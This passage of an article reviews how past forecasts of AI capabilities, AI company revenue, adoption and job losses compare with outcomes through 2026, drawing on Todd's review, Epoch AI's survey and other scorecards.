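| Time horizon at 80% success | Most of the panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
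| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | AI apparently solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take years |

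Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next step after 10% to add only two points will predict a score that is much too low.

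The review is less conclusive than its list of misses suggests. The capability forecasts all depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so one wrong assumption produced several misses. Todd also chose which predictions to examine. But he reports that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

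Other scorecards show a smaller bias. Epoch AI examined forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one of the other four benchmarks, software repair, and too low on cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. In an earlier survey, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited their forecasts six years later and found that overall they had the pace "just right".

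The 421 forecasters did better on FrontierMath than the expert panel, probably because the group was weighted toward AI enthusiasts, whose forecasts look skilled in a year of fast progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2030. Yet those who gave the earliest dates for such machines were no more accurate than the others. Individual enthusiasts also missed badly. *2025 in AI predictions* grades as false a programmer's prediction that an AI would prove theorems as well as he could by the end of 2025, on which he had offered to bet up to $100,000.

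Even the enthusiasts expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Because governments respond to what voters worry about, this second error suggests that people who follow AI closely may expect political action too soon.

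### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Forecasters have recently underestimated what AI can do and what people will pay for it, while those who raised earlier alarms overestimated how soon machines would take jobs. The two groups were answering different questions. The 1964 committee and the BBC inferred what would happen to workers directly from what machines could do, without accounting for adoption or the new jobs that might appear. Most of the recent forecasters in Todd's review did not make that inference, and they correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

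Revenue falls between the two because it shows that customers value AI but not how they use it. At $100 billion a year, the two companies' revenue is less than 1% of what US employers pay in wages. But if all of it paid for agents that cost 3% as much as a person, it would buy as much work as $3.3 trillion in wages. Much of the revenue clearly comes from work that nobody would have paid a person to do, or employment would already have collapsed. Knowing the revenue in advance would therefore have done little to help a forecaster predict layoffs.

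Forecasts of job losses are also harder to score because a forecast can't be proved wrong if its date keeps moving. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the large wave of layoffs some people expected that year did not come. Goldman Sachs considers the wave delayed and expects another year of little hiring and little firing. The bank may be right, particularly if firms save their cuts for a recession.

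Economists' forecasts of adoption can be checked sooner. Their median forecast is that AI will assist 10.1% of work hours in 2030. Reaching that from the 5.7% that Todd reports for the end of 2025 would require growth of only about 15% a year, and the share had risen by about 70% since the 2024 estimate. The two sources may not measure quite the same thing, but if they do, and the share keeps growing at even half that rate, it will pass 10% before the end of 2027. The economists would then have overestimated the adoption lag, their main reason for expecting an ordinary economy. They could still be right about jobs, since people still work the hours that AI assists.
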